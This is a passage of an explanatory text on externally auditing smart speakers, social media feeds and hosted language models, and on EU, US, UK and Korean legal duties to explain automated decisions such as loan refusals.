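In October 2025, Liu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked three smart speakers with default settings dozens of questions about privacy. The table shows some of the results.

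| Spoken request | Amazon Alexa | Google Home | Apple HomePod mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk me through my privacy settings | Pointed to the app or website | Pointed to a website | Refused |
| Delete my voice recordings | Deleted them after asking for confirmation | Deleted only the most recent activity | Had no answer |
| What data do you collect from me? | Explained that audio goes to Amazon after the wake word | Described Google's practices in general | Stayed silent |
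| Where are my recordings stored? | Didn't know | Didn't understand | Couldn't find "that in your home" |
| Are you listening right now? | Explained the blue light | Explained its standby mode | Said it listens only when the user is talking to it |

Google Home answered about 12 of 38 privacy questions satisfactorily, and the HomePod answered one of 19. Small changes in wording made a large difference. When the researchers asked Alexa "What information do you collect from me?", it gave an unhelpful answer from Quora. When they asked "What kind of information do you collect from me?", it gave the relevant answer in the table. An owner who used the first wording could reasonably have concluded that Alexa couldn't answer.

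Google's reply about deletion could mislead people more seriously, because someone who asked the assistant to delete their voice recordings and heard "No problem" might not notice that it had deleted only the latest activity. When the researchers asked it to delete all their recordings, it sent them to the My Activity page in the Google Home app. It asked an unfamiliar speaker to verify their voice before deleting anything, but after repeated attempts it went ahead without verification.

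These results probably describe the older assistants. Alexa deleted recordings on command, which Alexa+ doesn't do. Google's speaker used the phrase "assistant activity", which suggests it was running Google Assistant rather than Gemini for Home, the language-model assistant that is replacing it. The newer assistants may understand the questions better, but they could also give wrong answers more fluently.

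Liu and colleagues saw this happen with their own prototype, Nexa. They built it on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, to explain data practices and change privacy settings in conversation. Eleven people, most of them comfortable with technology, tried it alongside an imitation of the Alexa app. They liked Nexa for quick questions but preferred the app for deleting data or opting out of tracking, because they wanted to see that the change had gone through. Nexa sometimes made things up despite strict instructions. A company could reduce this risk by using the language model to interpret the question and a log like Mycroft's to supply the answer.

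## Measuring deployed systems from outside

CheckMyVA could display only the records that Amazon and Google supplied. To test a company's claims about its system, researchers need evidence from another source. They can run test accounts whose activity they fully control, ask volunteers to donate records of what a platform showed them, or log which servers a device contacts. In an audit, they compare this evidence with what the company tells its users. For example, if researchers know that a test account has never posted a comment, they can spot a false statement about its comments without seeing the platform's code.

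### Buying ads to test Facebook's explanations

Facebook lets users click "Why am I seeing this?" next to an ad. In the version researchers tested before 2018, a typical explanation gave one reason, such as the advertiser wanting to reach people interested in electronic music, and added that there might be others, including the user's age and location.

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, tested Facebook's explanations of why users see particular ads. They recruited 35 volunteers through co-workers and family, and a browser extension recorded 26,173 ads the volunteers saw, along with Facebook's explanations. The researchers then ran 135 ad campaigns aimed at the volunteers, 96 of which reached at least one volunteer. Because they had chosen the audience for each campaign, they knew what a complete explanation would include.

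In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had two or three attributes, such as interests in video games and photography. Facebook never named more than one attribute in its explanations. If the attributes were of the same type, Facebook named the most common, so it named video games (915 million people) rather than photography (659 million). If the types differed, it gave priority to demographic attributes, then interests, then the advertiser's own contact lists, then behaviour.

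An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive interest by also requiring a very common one. According to Quartz, Facebook replied that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews ads before they run. Even if it does, users who see an honest advertiser's ad still get only one of the two or three reasons it was shown to them.

Some explanations also suggested reasons that didn't exist. In 65 campaigns, the researchers set no location, but every explanation said they might want to reach adults in the user's location. Facebook's use of the word "may" keeps this from being strictly false, so Andreou and colleagues class it as misleading rather than incorrect. They don't think Facebook did it on purpose.

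The donated data showed, without any experiment, that Facebook's disclosures contradicted each other. Facebook had a page listing the attributes it had inferred about each user, but for 24 of the 35 volunteers, the ad explanations named attributes that had never appeared there, 205 in total. The page also gave reasons for the interests it listed, but 97% of the reasons were vague. For example, Facebook might tell a user that they had liked a page related to pizza, but not which page.

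One counterexample, even from a sample of 35 acquaintances, is enough to prove that explanations are not always complete. Proving that Facebook always follows a rule is much harder. The explanation showed the most common attribute in all 23 campaigns that tested this rule, but if Facebook broke the rule in a tenth of campaigns, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing no exceptions in 23.

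The experiment also covered only the advertiser's part of the decision. It left out the auction that Facebook runs to choose among the ads a user could see. The result of that auction depends on every competing advertiser.

### Test accounts on TikTok

TikTok gives users explanations for some of the videos it recommends. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated accounts and compared TikTok's explanations with what the accounts had done. One account never commented on anything, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account.

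Other reasons were generic, such as the video's popularity in the user's country. Some of these appeared in every explanation. They may well have been true, but they don't help a user understand why TikTok chose one popular video over another.

TikTok also gives users controls, and researchers can test whether these work. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, studied the "Not Interested" button with a method they call cloning, which copies one account's viewing history to new accounts by imitating the app's network traffic. The experiment had three phases:

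1. An account searches for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watches 25 of the results. It then goes through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.
2. The researchers clone this account into four. Over the next 200 videos, two of the clones skip everything, while the other two mark videos on the topic as "Not Interested".
3. Over another 200 videos, one clone from each pair carries on as before and the other goes back to watching the topic.

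The researchers ran this five times for each topic, alongside control accounts. Because the clones start with the same history, any consistent difference between them afterwards very probably comes from differences in their activity after cloning.

Both skipping and the button reduced the number of videos on the topic. The button usually worked better, but TikTok hides it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. It might work even better for real users, because the test accounts watched each video before rejecting it, which sent TikTok a mixed signal.

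When clones went back to watching a topic, it often took over their feeds again, more so for cooking and fitness than for betting. The paper's abstract says this happens once accounts stop signalling disinterest. But these accounts had also started watching the topic again, which could itself explain why TikTok showed them more of it. The experiment doesn't test what happens to someone who only stops pressing the button.

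*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) measured how closely TikTok's ads followed users' interests. The effect was 84 to 93 percentage points for disclosed and undisclosed ads shown to minors, compared with 10 to 16 points for formal ads shown to adults. The paper describes the effect on minors as five to eight times larger, but this compares different kinds of ads. TikTok personalises its whole feed, and an undisclosed ad can look like any other video, so it could match a child's interests closely even if no advertiser had asked to reach children. The result is still worrying for parents, since the child sees the same ad either way.

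These findings may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their results often held only for a short time. An audit of a feed is therefore best read as a description of the product at the time of the audit.

### From Alexa requests to online ads

A smart speaker is harder to audit than a feed because it shows its owner little. For *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022), Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues set up nine Echos, each with its own Amazon account and an assigned interest, such as fashion or pets. They installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in the matching category on each Echo and had a computer speak the sample commands aloud. A control account used no skills.

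The researchers sent the speakers' internet traffic through their own router. The traffic was encrypted, so the researchers could see which servers the speakers contacted but not the data sent to them. Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and 31 contacted outside companies, some of which specialise in advertising and tracking. The researchers could find privacy policies for only 188 skills, and 129 of these policies mentioned neither Alexa nor Amazon.

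To find out whether anyone used the data for advertising, they logged in to each account in a web browser and visited sites where advertisers bid for space and the bids are visible in the browser. Advertisers tend to bid more when they know something about the visitor, so higher bids suggest that they have received information from the speaker.

Installing skills made no clear difference to the bids, but using them did. Iqbal and colleagues also asked Amazon three times for the data it held on each account, including any advertising interests it had inferred. The table combines the two sets of results.

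| Account's interest | Median bid compared with control | Significantly higher bids? | Interests Amazon reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 5.2 times | Yes | None |
| Religion | 4.0 times | Yes | None |
| Connected cars | 3.3 times | Yes | None |
| Dating | 3.3 times | Yes | None |
| Navigation and travel | 3.3 times | Yes | None |
| Fashion | 3.0 times | Yes | Fashion, beauty, video entertainment |
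| Smart home | 2.4 times | No | Electronics, DIY, home and kitchen, pet supplies |
| Wine and drinks | 2.2 times | No | None |
| Health and fitness | 1.9 times | No | Electronics, DIY |

According to the paper's abstract, using a smart speaker led to bids up to 30 times higher. That figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the average bid for the control account. Overall, bids for the health and fitness account were not significantly higher than for the control, so the medians give a better idea of the effect.

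Each interest had only one account, and all nine comparisons used the same control account. If the control account had attracted unusually low bids by chance, every other account would have looked valuable. The accounts received similar bids before they used any skills, which makes this less likely, but the evidence would have been more convincing with several accounts for each interest.

The navigation skills contacted only Amazon's servers, but bids for that account still rose. This suggests that the information reached advertisers through Amazon, although the researchers couldn't observe how. They did see 41 advertisers matching their own browser identifiers with Amazon's, a common step in sharing data about users.

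Before the study, Amazon's Alexa privacy pages didn't mention using people's interactions with Alexa to target ads. Amazon added this disclosure after the researchers released an early version of their paper. The audit therefore improved what Amazon told its customers, but the paper contains no evidence that Amazon changed how it used the data.

The later study *Echoes of Privacy* (2024) compared several voice assistants using 24,530 voice queries in 1,171 experiments over 20 months. Google Assistant inferred demographic labels and kept revising them. Alexa assigned interests mainly when people gave explicit shopping commands. The study found no evidence that Siri profiled users by voice, although Apple's privacy policy allows this. Apple may not do everything its policy allows, or it may use the data in ways the experiments couldn't detect.

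### Asking the company for its data

Anyone in the European Union or Britain can carry out a simple audit by requesting the data a company holds on them. The legal scholar Guido Noto La Diega tried this with Amazon. *Transparency on Paper, Black Box in Practice* (Della Valentina, 2026) reports that he received only part of his data, in "hundreds of obscure spreadsheets". These came without any explanation and didn't include a profile of what Amazon had inferred about him.

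Amazon may have withheld the profile, already deleted it, or never inferred anything it counted as a profile. A customer can't tell which from a single request, because the customer has to rely on Amazon to search its own systems.

Test accounts make data requests more informative, because the researchers know what each account has done. Five of the six Echo accounts that attracted significantly higher bids had no advertising interests in the data Amazon returned. Amazon first listed interests for the health and fitness account, but two later downloads had no file of interests for it. These differences show that the data didn't contain everything an owner would need to understand the ads, but they don't prove that Amazon hid anything, since advertisers could have acted on information other than these interests.

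The attributes that Facebook listed for its users changed by about 4% a day, so someone who requested their data a month after seeing a strange ad could easily miss the attribute behind it.

### Intent, single outputs and access

Audits are good at measuring behaviour and finding contradictions, but they rarely establish what a company intended. When TikTok wrongly told a test account that it had commented on similar videos, the software might have picked a stock phrase at random, or confused the account with others that watched the same videos. An internal email or the code might show which happened, but more test accounts probably wouldn't.

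A single output is also hard to explain with an audit. An ad for Dyson vacuum cleaners appeared once in the Echo experiment, on the smart home account, which had used a Dyson skill. The ad might have appeared without the skill, even though the connection seems obvious. The researchers could compare hundreds of bids across accounts, but they couldn't rerun that one auction without the skill. Explanation methods based on queries get closer to the cause of one output, but they require a system that accepts the same input many times and doesn't change between queries, and a social media feed meets neither condition.

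Auditors with inside access could fill some of these gaps, but access doesn't guarantee a good test. The European Union's Digital Services Act bans large platforms from using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, to target ads. It also requires them to undergo independent audits, which cover this ban among other rules. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), YouTube's auditors relied on the fact that advertisers can choose only from an approved list of options, none of which uses sensitive categories. Meta's auditors noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used.

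These checks show that YouTube and Meta had rules, but not who saw the ads. An advertiser might reach people with diabetes by combining several harmless-looking interests. To test for this, auditors could set up accounts that differ only in signs of the illness and compare the ads they receive.

Companies control much of the access that outside auditors need. Facebook usually stopped supplying explanations after about ten requests an hour, so one account would have needed 109 days to collect them for all 26,173 ads. When Iqbal and colleagues studied the Echo, encryption limited what they could see, and they suggest giving auditors a debugging interface on the device itself. Kaplan and colleagues had to modify TikTok's app, intercept its traffic and solve some "prove you are human" puzzles by hand.

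Terms of service are another barrier. The Facebook researchers could comply with the terms because their volunteers had consented. But platforms commonly prohibit fake accounts and automated data collection, so researchers who use test accounts risk losing them or facing legal action. Companies have a legitimate interest in stopping spam, but the same rules let them stop audits. A safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, would reduce the legal risk, but the company could still close their accounts.

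### What developers can learn from documentation

Developers who build products on a closed model are outsiders too, even though they pay for access, and they depend heavily on what the provider publishes. This often includes a system card, which describes how the provider tested the model's abilities and risks and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's 60-page account of GPT-4's risks was an early example.

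The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on such disclosures. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that other products build on.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered information on the other six themselves, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked.

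| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM a score of 95, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The overall average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The latest fall is partly due to a harder test, because the researchers replaced many indicators and made others stricter. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

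A total score is only a rough guide for a developer, because each indicator counts equally. A company gets the same credit for disclosing its water use in training as for publishing a log of changes to its model. A developer who has to keep a product working should look at particular indicators, such as whether the provider explains how it numbers and retires versions. Another indicator covers quantization, which stores a model's internal numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run and can alter its answers.

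The index also measures only what companies disclose, not whether their products behave as they say. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published test results but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model whose system card reports 90% on a law exam may have seen some of the questions during training.

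Even a perfect system card describes only the model, not the product a developer builds with it. A lender that adds its own instructions, documents and cut-offs to a model has to test the combined system itself.

### Detecting a silent change

Providers can change a model without telling the developers who rely on it. A developer can watch for this by sending the same requests at intervals and comparing the answers. A language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the developer has to compare how often each answer occurs.

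Suppose a lender uses a hosted model to assess letters about applicants' income. The lender sends the same borderline letter 200 times in April and 200 times in October, with the same instructions and settings.

| Answer | April | October | Expected each month if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 120 | 90 | 105 |
| Refer to a person | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Reject | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The expected counts are the averages of the two months. A chi-squared test measures how far the real counts are from them:

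χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected ≈ 11.7

The sum covers all six observed counts. If nothing had changed, a value this high would occur only about three times in 1,000, so the lender has good reason to suspect a change.

To measure the size of the change, the lender can add up the differences between the two months' shares and halve the total:

½ · (|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.30 − 0.35| + |0.10 − 0.20|) = 0.15

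At least 15% of the answers to this letter would have to change to turn April's pattern into October's.

Smaller changes take many more queries to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the acceptance rate had fallen from 60% to 55%, the lender would need to repeat the query about 1,500 times in each round. At a tenth of a cent per query, the two rounds would cost $3 in total, so money isn't the main obstacle to testing a single letter.

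False alarms are a bigger problem. If the lender tests 100 letters and counts any difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time as a change, it can expect about five false alarms per round even if the model stays the same. Dividing the 5% by 100 gives a safer cut-off of 0.05%, but the difference between April and October would no longer count as a change. The lender could then repeat the test on that letter with more queries.

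Longer answers are harder to compare because almost every one is unique. The developer can instead compare a simple feature, such as how often the model refuses to answer or which income figure it extracts from a payslip. Running two batches in the same week also helps. If they differ as much as the April and October batches did, the provider may be splitting requests among several models.

A test that detects a change in the system's behavior doesn't identify the cause. The provider may have introduced a new model, quantized the old one, edited hidden instructions or adjusted a filter. A test that finds no change is also limited, since the model may handle the test letter as before but have become worse at reading letters in Polish. The developer should therefore choose test cases that resemble the product's real work, including those where a mistake would do the most harm.

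### The records a deployer lacks

If an applicant challenges a decision, the lender has to reconstruct what happened on the day it was made. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) point out that companies often log what they send to an AI service and what it returns, but not the other details that shaped the result.

Suppose someone who earns £2,400 a month, including overtime, applies for a loan in April. The lender's software sends their payslips and the lending policy to a hosted language model, which works out their income and recommends a decision. Other software applies the lender's cut-off and sends a refusal. When the applicant complains in October, the lender finds the payslips and the word "refuse" in its log. The table shows what else it would need to answer the complaint.

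| Missing record | What the lender could check with it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the provider has replaced the model since April |
| Instructions to the model | Whether they told it to ignore overtime |
| Documents the software retrieved | Whether it supplied an outdated lending policy |
| Settings and cut-offs | Whether the minimum income in April was £2,300 or £2,500 |
| Later processing | Whether other software turned "refer to a person" into "refuse" |

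Running the application again wouldn't establish why the system refused it in April. If the system now approves the loan, the April refusal may have been a mistake, or it may have been correct under a cut-off that the lender has since lowered. If the system refuses again, it may be for a different reason. If the lender asked the current model to explain the April refusal, the model would give a fluent answer, even though a different model may have made the decision.

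The lender can save much of this information itself, including its instructions, the retrieved documents, the cut-offs and the model's full answer. Only the provider can say exactly which model handled the request and whether the provider added hidden instructions. The lender therefore needs to ask for access to these details before it signs the contract, because the provider may no longer have them by the time someone complains.

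Keeping full records also puts applicants' privacy at risk, because the log would contain their payslips and perhaps their explanations of illness or debt. The lender could restrict who can open the log and delete each record after the complaint period ends. If the provider offers dated versions of its model, the lender could use one that will stay available throughout that period, so that it can at least rerun a disputed application on the same model.

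## What the law requires companies to explain

A rejected loan applicant's chance of getting a proper explanation depends partly on whether the lender has a legal duty to give one. In the European Union, duties to explain are spread across laws on privacy, AI, credit, work and online platforms. Several of these duties can apply when a lender refuses a loan, but almost none apply when a smart speaker malfunctions.

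| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Trigger | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 13–15 | An organisation tells people what it does with their data and, for some decisions, the logic involved | Obtaining the data, or a request from the person | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation offers the decision subject human review and a chance to contest | A significant decision made solely by automated means | 25 May 2018 |
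| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider tells the deployer how to interpret the system's output | Supplying a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | The provider or deployer tells people that AI is involved | Chatbots, AI-generated media, emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer explains a decision to the decision subject | A significant adverse decision based on certain high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
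| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender explains its assessment to an applicant who asks | Automated processing of personal data in the assessment | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform explains a decision to the worker | A decision that an automated system makes or supports | 2 December 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A hosting service gives a user its reasons | Restricting content or an account | 17 February 2024 |
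| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | An online platform tells users what mainly determines its recommendations | Using a recommendation system | 17 February 2024 |

Regulations bind companies directly. Directives work through national laws, so the dates for the two directives are when those laws should apply.

### The argument over the GDPR

An organisation that collects data from someone must tell them at the time what it will do with the data. If it gets the data elsewhere, it usually has a month to tell them. People can also ask later for a copy of their data, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. For decisions covered by Article 22, it must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for the person.

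Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a company bases "solely" on automated processing. Companies may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. If a bank employee seriously reviews each file, the bank's decisions can fall outside Article 22. However, the EU's top court has held that a credit agency's score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

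None of these articles contains the word "explanation", but Recital 71 does, listing the right to "obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among suitable safeguards. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman nevertheless argued in a widely read 2017 paper that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied the same year that no such right existed. Della Valentina recounts that some drafts of the GDPR had included an explicit right, which the legislators moved to the recital. The recital's safeguards are otherwise almost identical to those in Article 22, so the right's omission from the article looked deliberate. Wachter and her co-authors also thought that Articles 13 to 15 seemed to require only a description of the system before any decision.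 On this reading, a lender would have to publish only its general criteria.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. They also doubted that describing a system is separate from explaining its decisions, since someone who knows exactly how a system works and what data it received can work out the result. This is true of the three-feature credit score, where anyone with the formula and the file can calculate the 300 points, but much less true of a language model.

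Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé proposed a "right to legibility". They read the articles together with the recital and concluded that people should be able to understand their data and how a company uses it to make decisions. They also argued that Article 22 should still apply to a decision when a human has only given it a token signature.

Another argument is based on the right to contest a decision, since people can't effectively challenge a decision they don't understand. This is more convincing than the arguments about drafting history, but it shows only that people need enough information to challenge the decision. That may mean giving them their file and a rerun of the score rather than an account of the model.

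Even the scholars who found a right to explanation in the GDPR mostly tied it to Article 22, which does not cover trivial decisions or many of those in which a person plays a real part. The dispute reached the courts when Uber and Ola drivers, most of whom worked in Britain, sued the companies in the Netherlands for explanations of decisions about their work.

### A right in the AI Act, with awkward dates

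Article 86 of the AI Act more explicitly gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the decision's main elements. The right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated, but the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

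The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those for hiring, school admissions and credit scoring. It excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. It also doesn't apply where other laws make exceptions or where EU law already provides the same right.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret their output, and to supply instructions covering the systems' abilities and limits. The article gives nothing directly to the person a decision is about, but the deployer may need the instructions to answer that person.

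The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the main high-risk rules, including Article 13, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was the lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems.

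The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, so that article began to apply on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act. Deployers may now owe explanations more than a year before providers must give them the information those explanations would depend on. An employer that bought a closed hiring system can ask the supplier how it ranks candidates, but it can't rely on Article 13 to get an answer until December 2027.

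People may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed, so an employer could argue that no system legally has that status for now. A rejected candidate could answer that Article 86 refers to the systems listed in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed this article too when they rewrote the timetable in detail, but did not. Both readings are defensible, and a court may have to choose between them.

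Under the amended transitional rules, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could exempt these operators from Article 86 as well as from the technical requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. But a private employer could keep an unchanged hiring system and perhaps never owe its rejected candidates an explanation under the Act.

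Article 50 has fewer such complications but requires much less. Providers must tell people that they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious. A chatbot's provider can meet this duty by having the chatbot identify itself as AI, without explaining any of its answers. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions. Providers must also mark AI-generated content, though systems already on the market in August have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

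### Credit, platform work and feeds

Since 20 November 2026, national laws based on the new Consumer Credit Directive should let people who are refused credit ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation if its assessment of them involved automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. Applicants can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

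"Involved" is a much easier condition to meet than "solely". Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that this directive, not Article 86, now governs explanations of credit scores, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides a right to an explanation. But the directive excludes mortgages and, generally, loans above €100,000, so applicants for those might still need to rely on Article 86.

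The directive also limits lenders' assessments to relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. This makes the right to explanation more useful, because an applicant who learns that their score depended on their friends' social media profiles can cite a rule against it.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, whether or not they are employees. Platforms must tell them about automated monitoring and decision systems by their first working day, before important changes and whenever they ask. Workers can request an explanation of any decision that such a system makes or supports.

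Platforms must explain their most serious decisions to workers without being asked. A platform that suspends an account or refuses to pay for completed work must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what their feeds recommend, why some matter more than others, and any options users have for changing them. Small companies are mostly exempt. Very large platforms must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. These rules don't require TikTok to explain why it chose a particular video, but the Act does require platforms to show, with each ad, the main factors that determined who would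 see it.

Users get an individual statement of reasons when a service removes their post or suspends their account. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must give the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, whether the service used automated means, and how to seek redress. Online platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database, and studies have found large differences in what platforms submit. The paper calls the statement of reasons the most developed existing record of individual decisions with content prescribed by law.

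The difference between the two duties roughly follows Lazar's view that explaining a feed as a whole is more urgent than explaining one post's position. This difference leaves a gap for people whose posts stop reaching anyone. The platform owes them reasons if it deliberately demoted a post for breaking its rules, but not if its ranking system predicted that few people would like the post, and users can't easily tell which happened.

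### Why Alexa falls through the gaps

Alexa owners in the EU have the ordinary GDPR rights because their voice recordings are personal data. Della Valentina finds Amazon's Italian privacy notice too generic because it gives examples of data and uses instead of full lists.

Even with a better notice, an owner still wouldn't learn why the lamp came on. The main duty to describe the logic of a decision depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and switching on a lamp has no such effect. Della Valentina thinks nothing Alexa has done so far has had one either, even in smart homes, and that Alexa+ doesn't change this.

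Most of the AI Act doesn't apply to Alexa either. The older version doesn't fit any of the Act's high-risk uses, so Amazon's main duty to Alexa owners is to make clear that they are talking to an AI system, which may already be obvious. Alexa's language model probably counts as a general-purpose model, and its provider would then have to prepare technical documentation. But that documentation is for regulators and companies that build on the model, and Alexa owners have no right to read it.

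Emotion recognition may be the exception. Alexa+ can reportedly understand a user's tone and adapt its reply. The AI Act lists emotion recognition systems as high-risk and defines them as systems intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. European data protection authorities regard voice data as inherently biometric. Della Valentina concludes that Alexa+ would probably be high-risk if it has this ability, though this depends on technical details that Amazon hasn't published.

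Those details could easily decide whether the definition applies. Suppose an owner says "No, that's wrong again" and Alexa+ apologises. If it detected anger in the pitch of the voice, it inferred an emotion from biometric data. If it inferred the anger only from the transcript, as a text chatbot could, the definition probably doesn't apply. The owner would hear the same apology either way. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on high-risk classification and on Article 50, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, but classifying a particular product will still require facts about how it works.

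High-risk status would also help owners less than Della Valentina suggests. She expects it to give them a right, under Articles 13 and 14, to an advance explanation of how the whole system works. But Article 13 requires the provider to inform deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act also exempts these people from deployers' obligations. A hotel that puts Echos in its rooms would therefore be entitled to the instructions, but a family with the same speaker would get them only if Amazon chose to publish them.

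The new timetable weakens the argument further. Della Valentina wrote before the high-risk duties for emotion recognition were postponed to December 2027. If Amazon puts the feature on the EU market before then and doesn't significantly change its design, the transitional rules could exempt it from those duties indefinitely. Article 50 would apply to the feature sooner, since it already requires deployers of emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

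Users would still be unlikely to get an explanation of a single action. Article 86 applies only to significant decisions about a person, and guessing that someone is annoyed isn't one. This could change as assistants take on more consequential tasks, but the duty to explain might then fall on someone else. If an insurer used a high-risk system to refuse health cover and Alexa+ only delivered the news, the insurer would owe the explanation.

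### Rules outside the European Union

The main American duty to explain comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. It is decades old and applies whether or not the lender uses AI. A lender that refuses a completed credit application has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

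The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders couldn't use the complexity of their algorithms as grounds for withholding reasons. A later administration can withdraw this guidance, but Regulation B itself has no exception for complex models.

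If the lender relied on a credit report when refusing the application, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. The applicant who scored 400 because she had no stable address and someone else's missed payment on file would probably get a notice listing both reasons. If the missed payment came from a credit agency, she could find it in the report and have it corrected. She wouldn't get a rerun of the score, but she could apply again. The notice and report would be more useful to her than any explanation the four computational methods produced.

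California is adding rules for decisions beyond credit. Its privacy regulator's regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education and healthcare. A business must give notice before it uses the technology. If a person asks, the business must explain the technology's logic and how it used the output to make a decision about them.

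California's rules also cover lending, but the privacy law behind them exempts much of the data that federal financial law regulates. Businesses can withhold trade secrets. The rules apply only if no human is meaningfully involved, so a company can avoid them by giving a qualified employee the time and authority to overrule the system, which might itself be an improvement.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make significant automated decisions on more legal grounds than before, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. These rules took effect in February 2026. Companies must give people information about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. It gives little detail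 on what the information must contain, so a British applicant may still have to argue over whether a list of general criteria is enough.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, including systems for loan screening and hiring. Companies that provide such AI must tell users in advance that a product uses it and must have a plan for explaining its results. As far as technically possible, explanations should cover the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data. The Act also states that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

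The phrase "as far as technically possible" sensibly allows for the difficulty of explaining neural networks, but it could reward companies for choosing systems they can't explain. Under Regulation B, by contrast, a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people unless the lender can identify its reasons. Korea's privacy law separately lets people request an explanation of a fully automated decision about them.

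### Scoring methods against the AI Act

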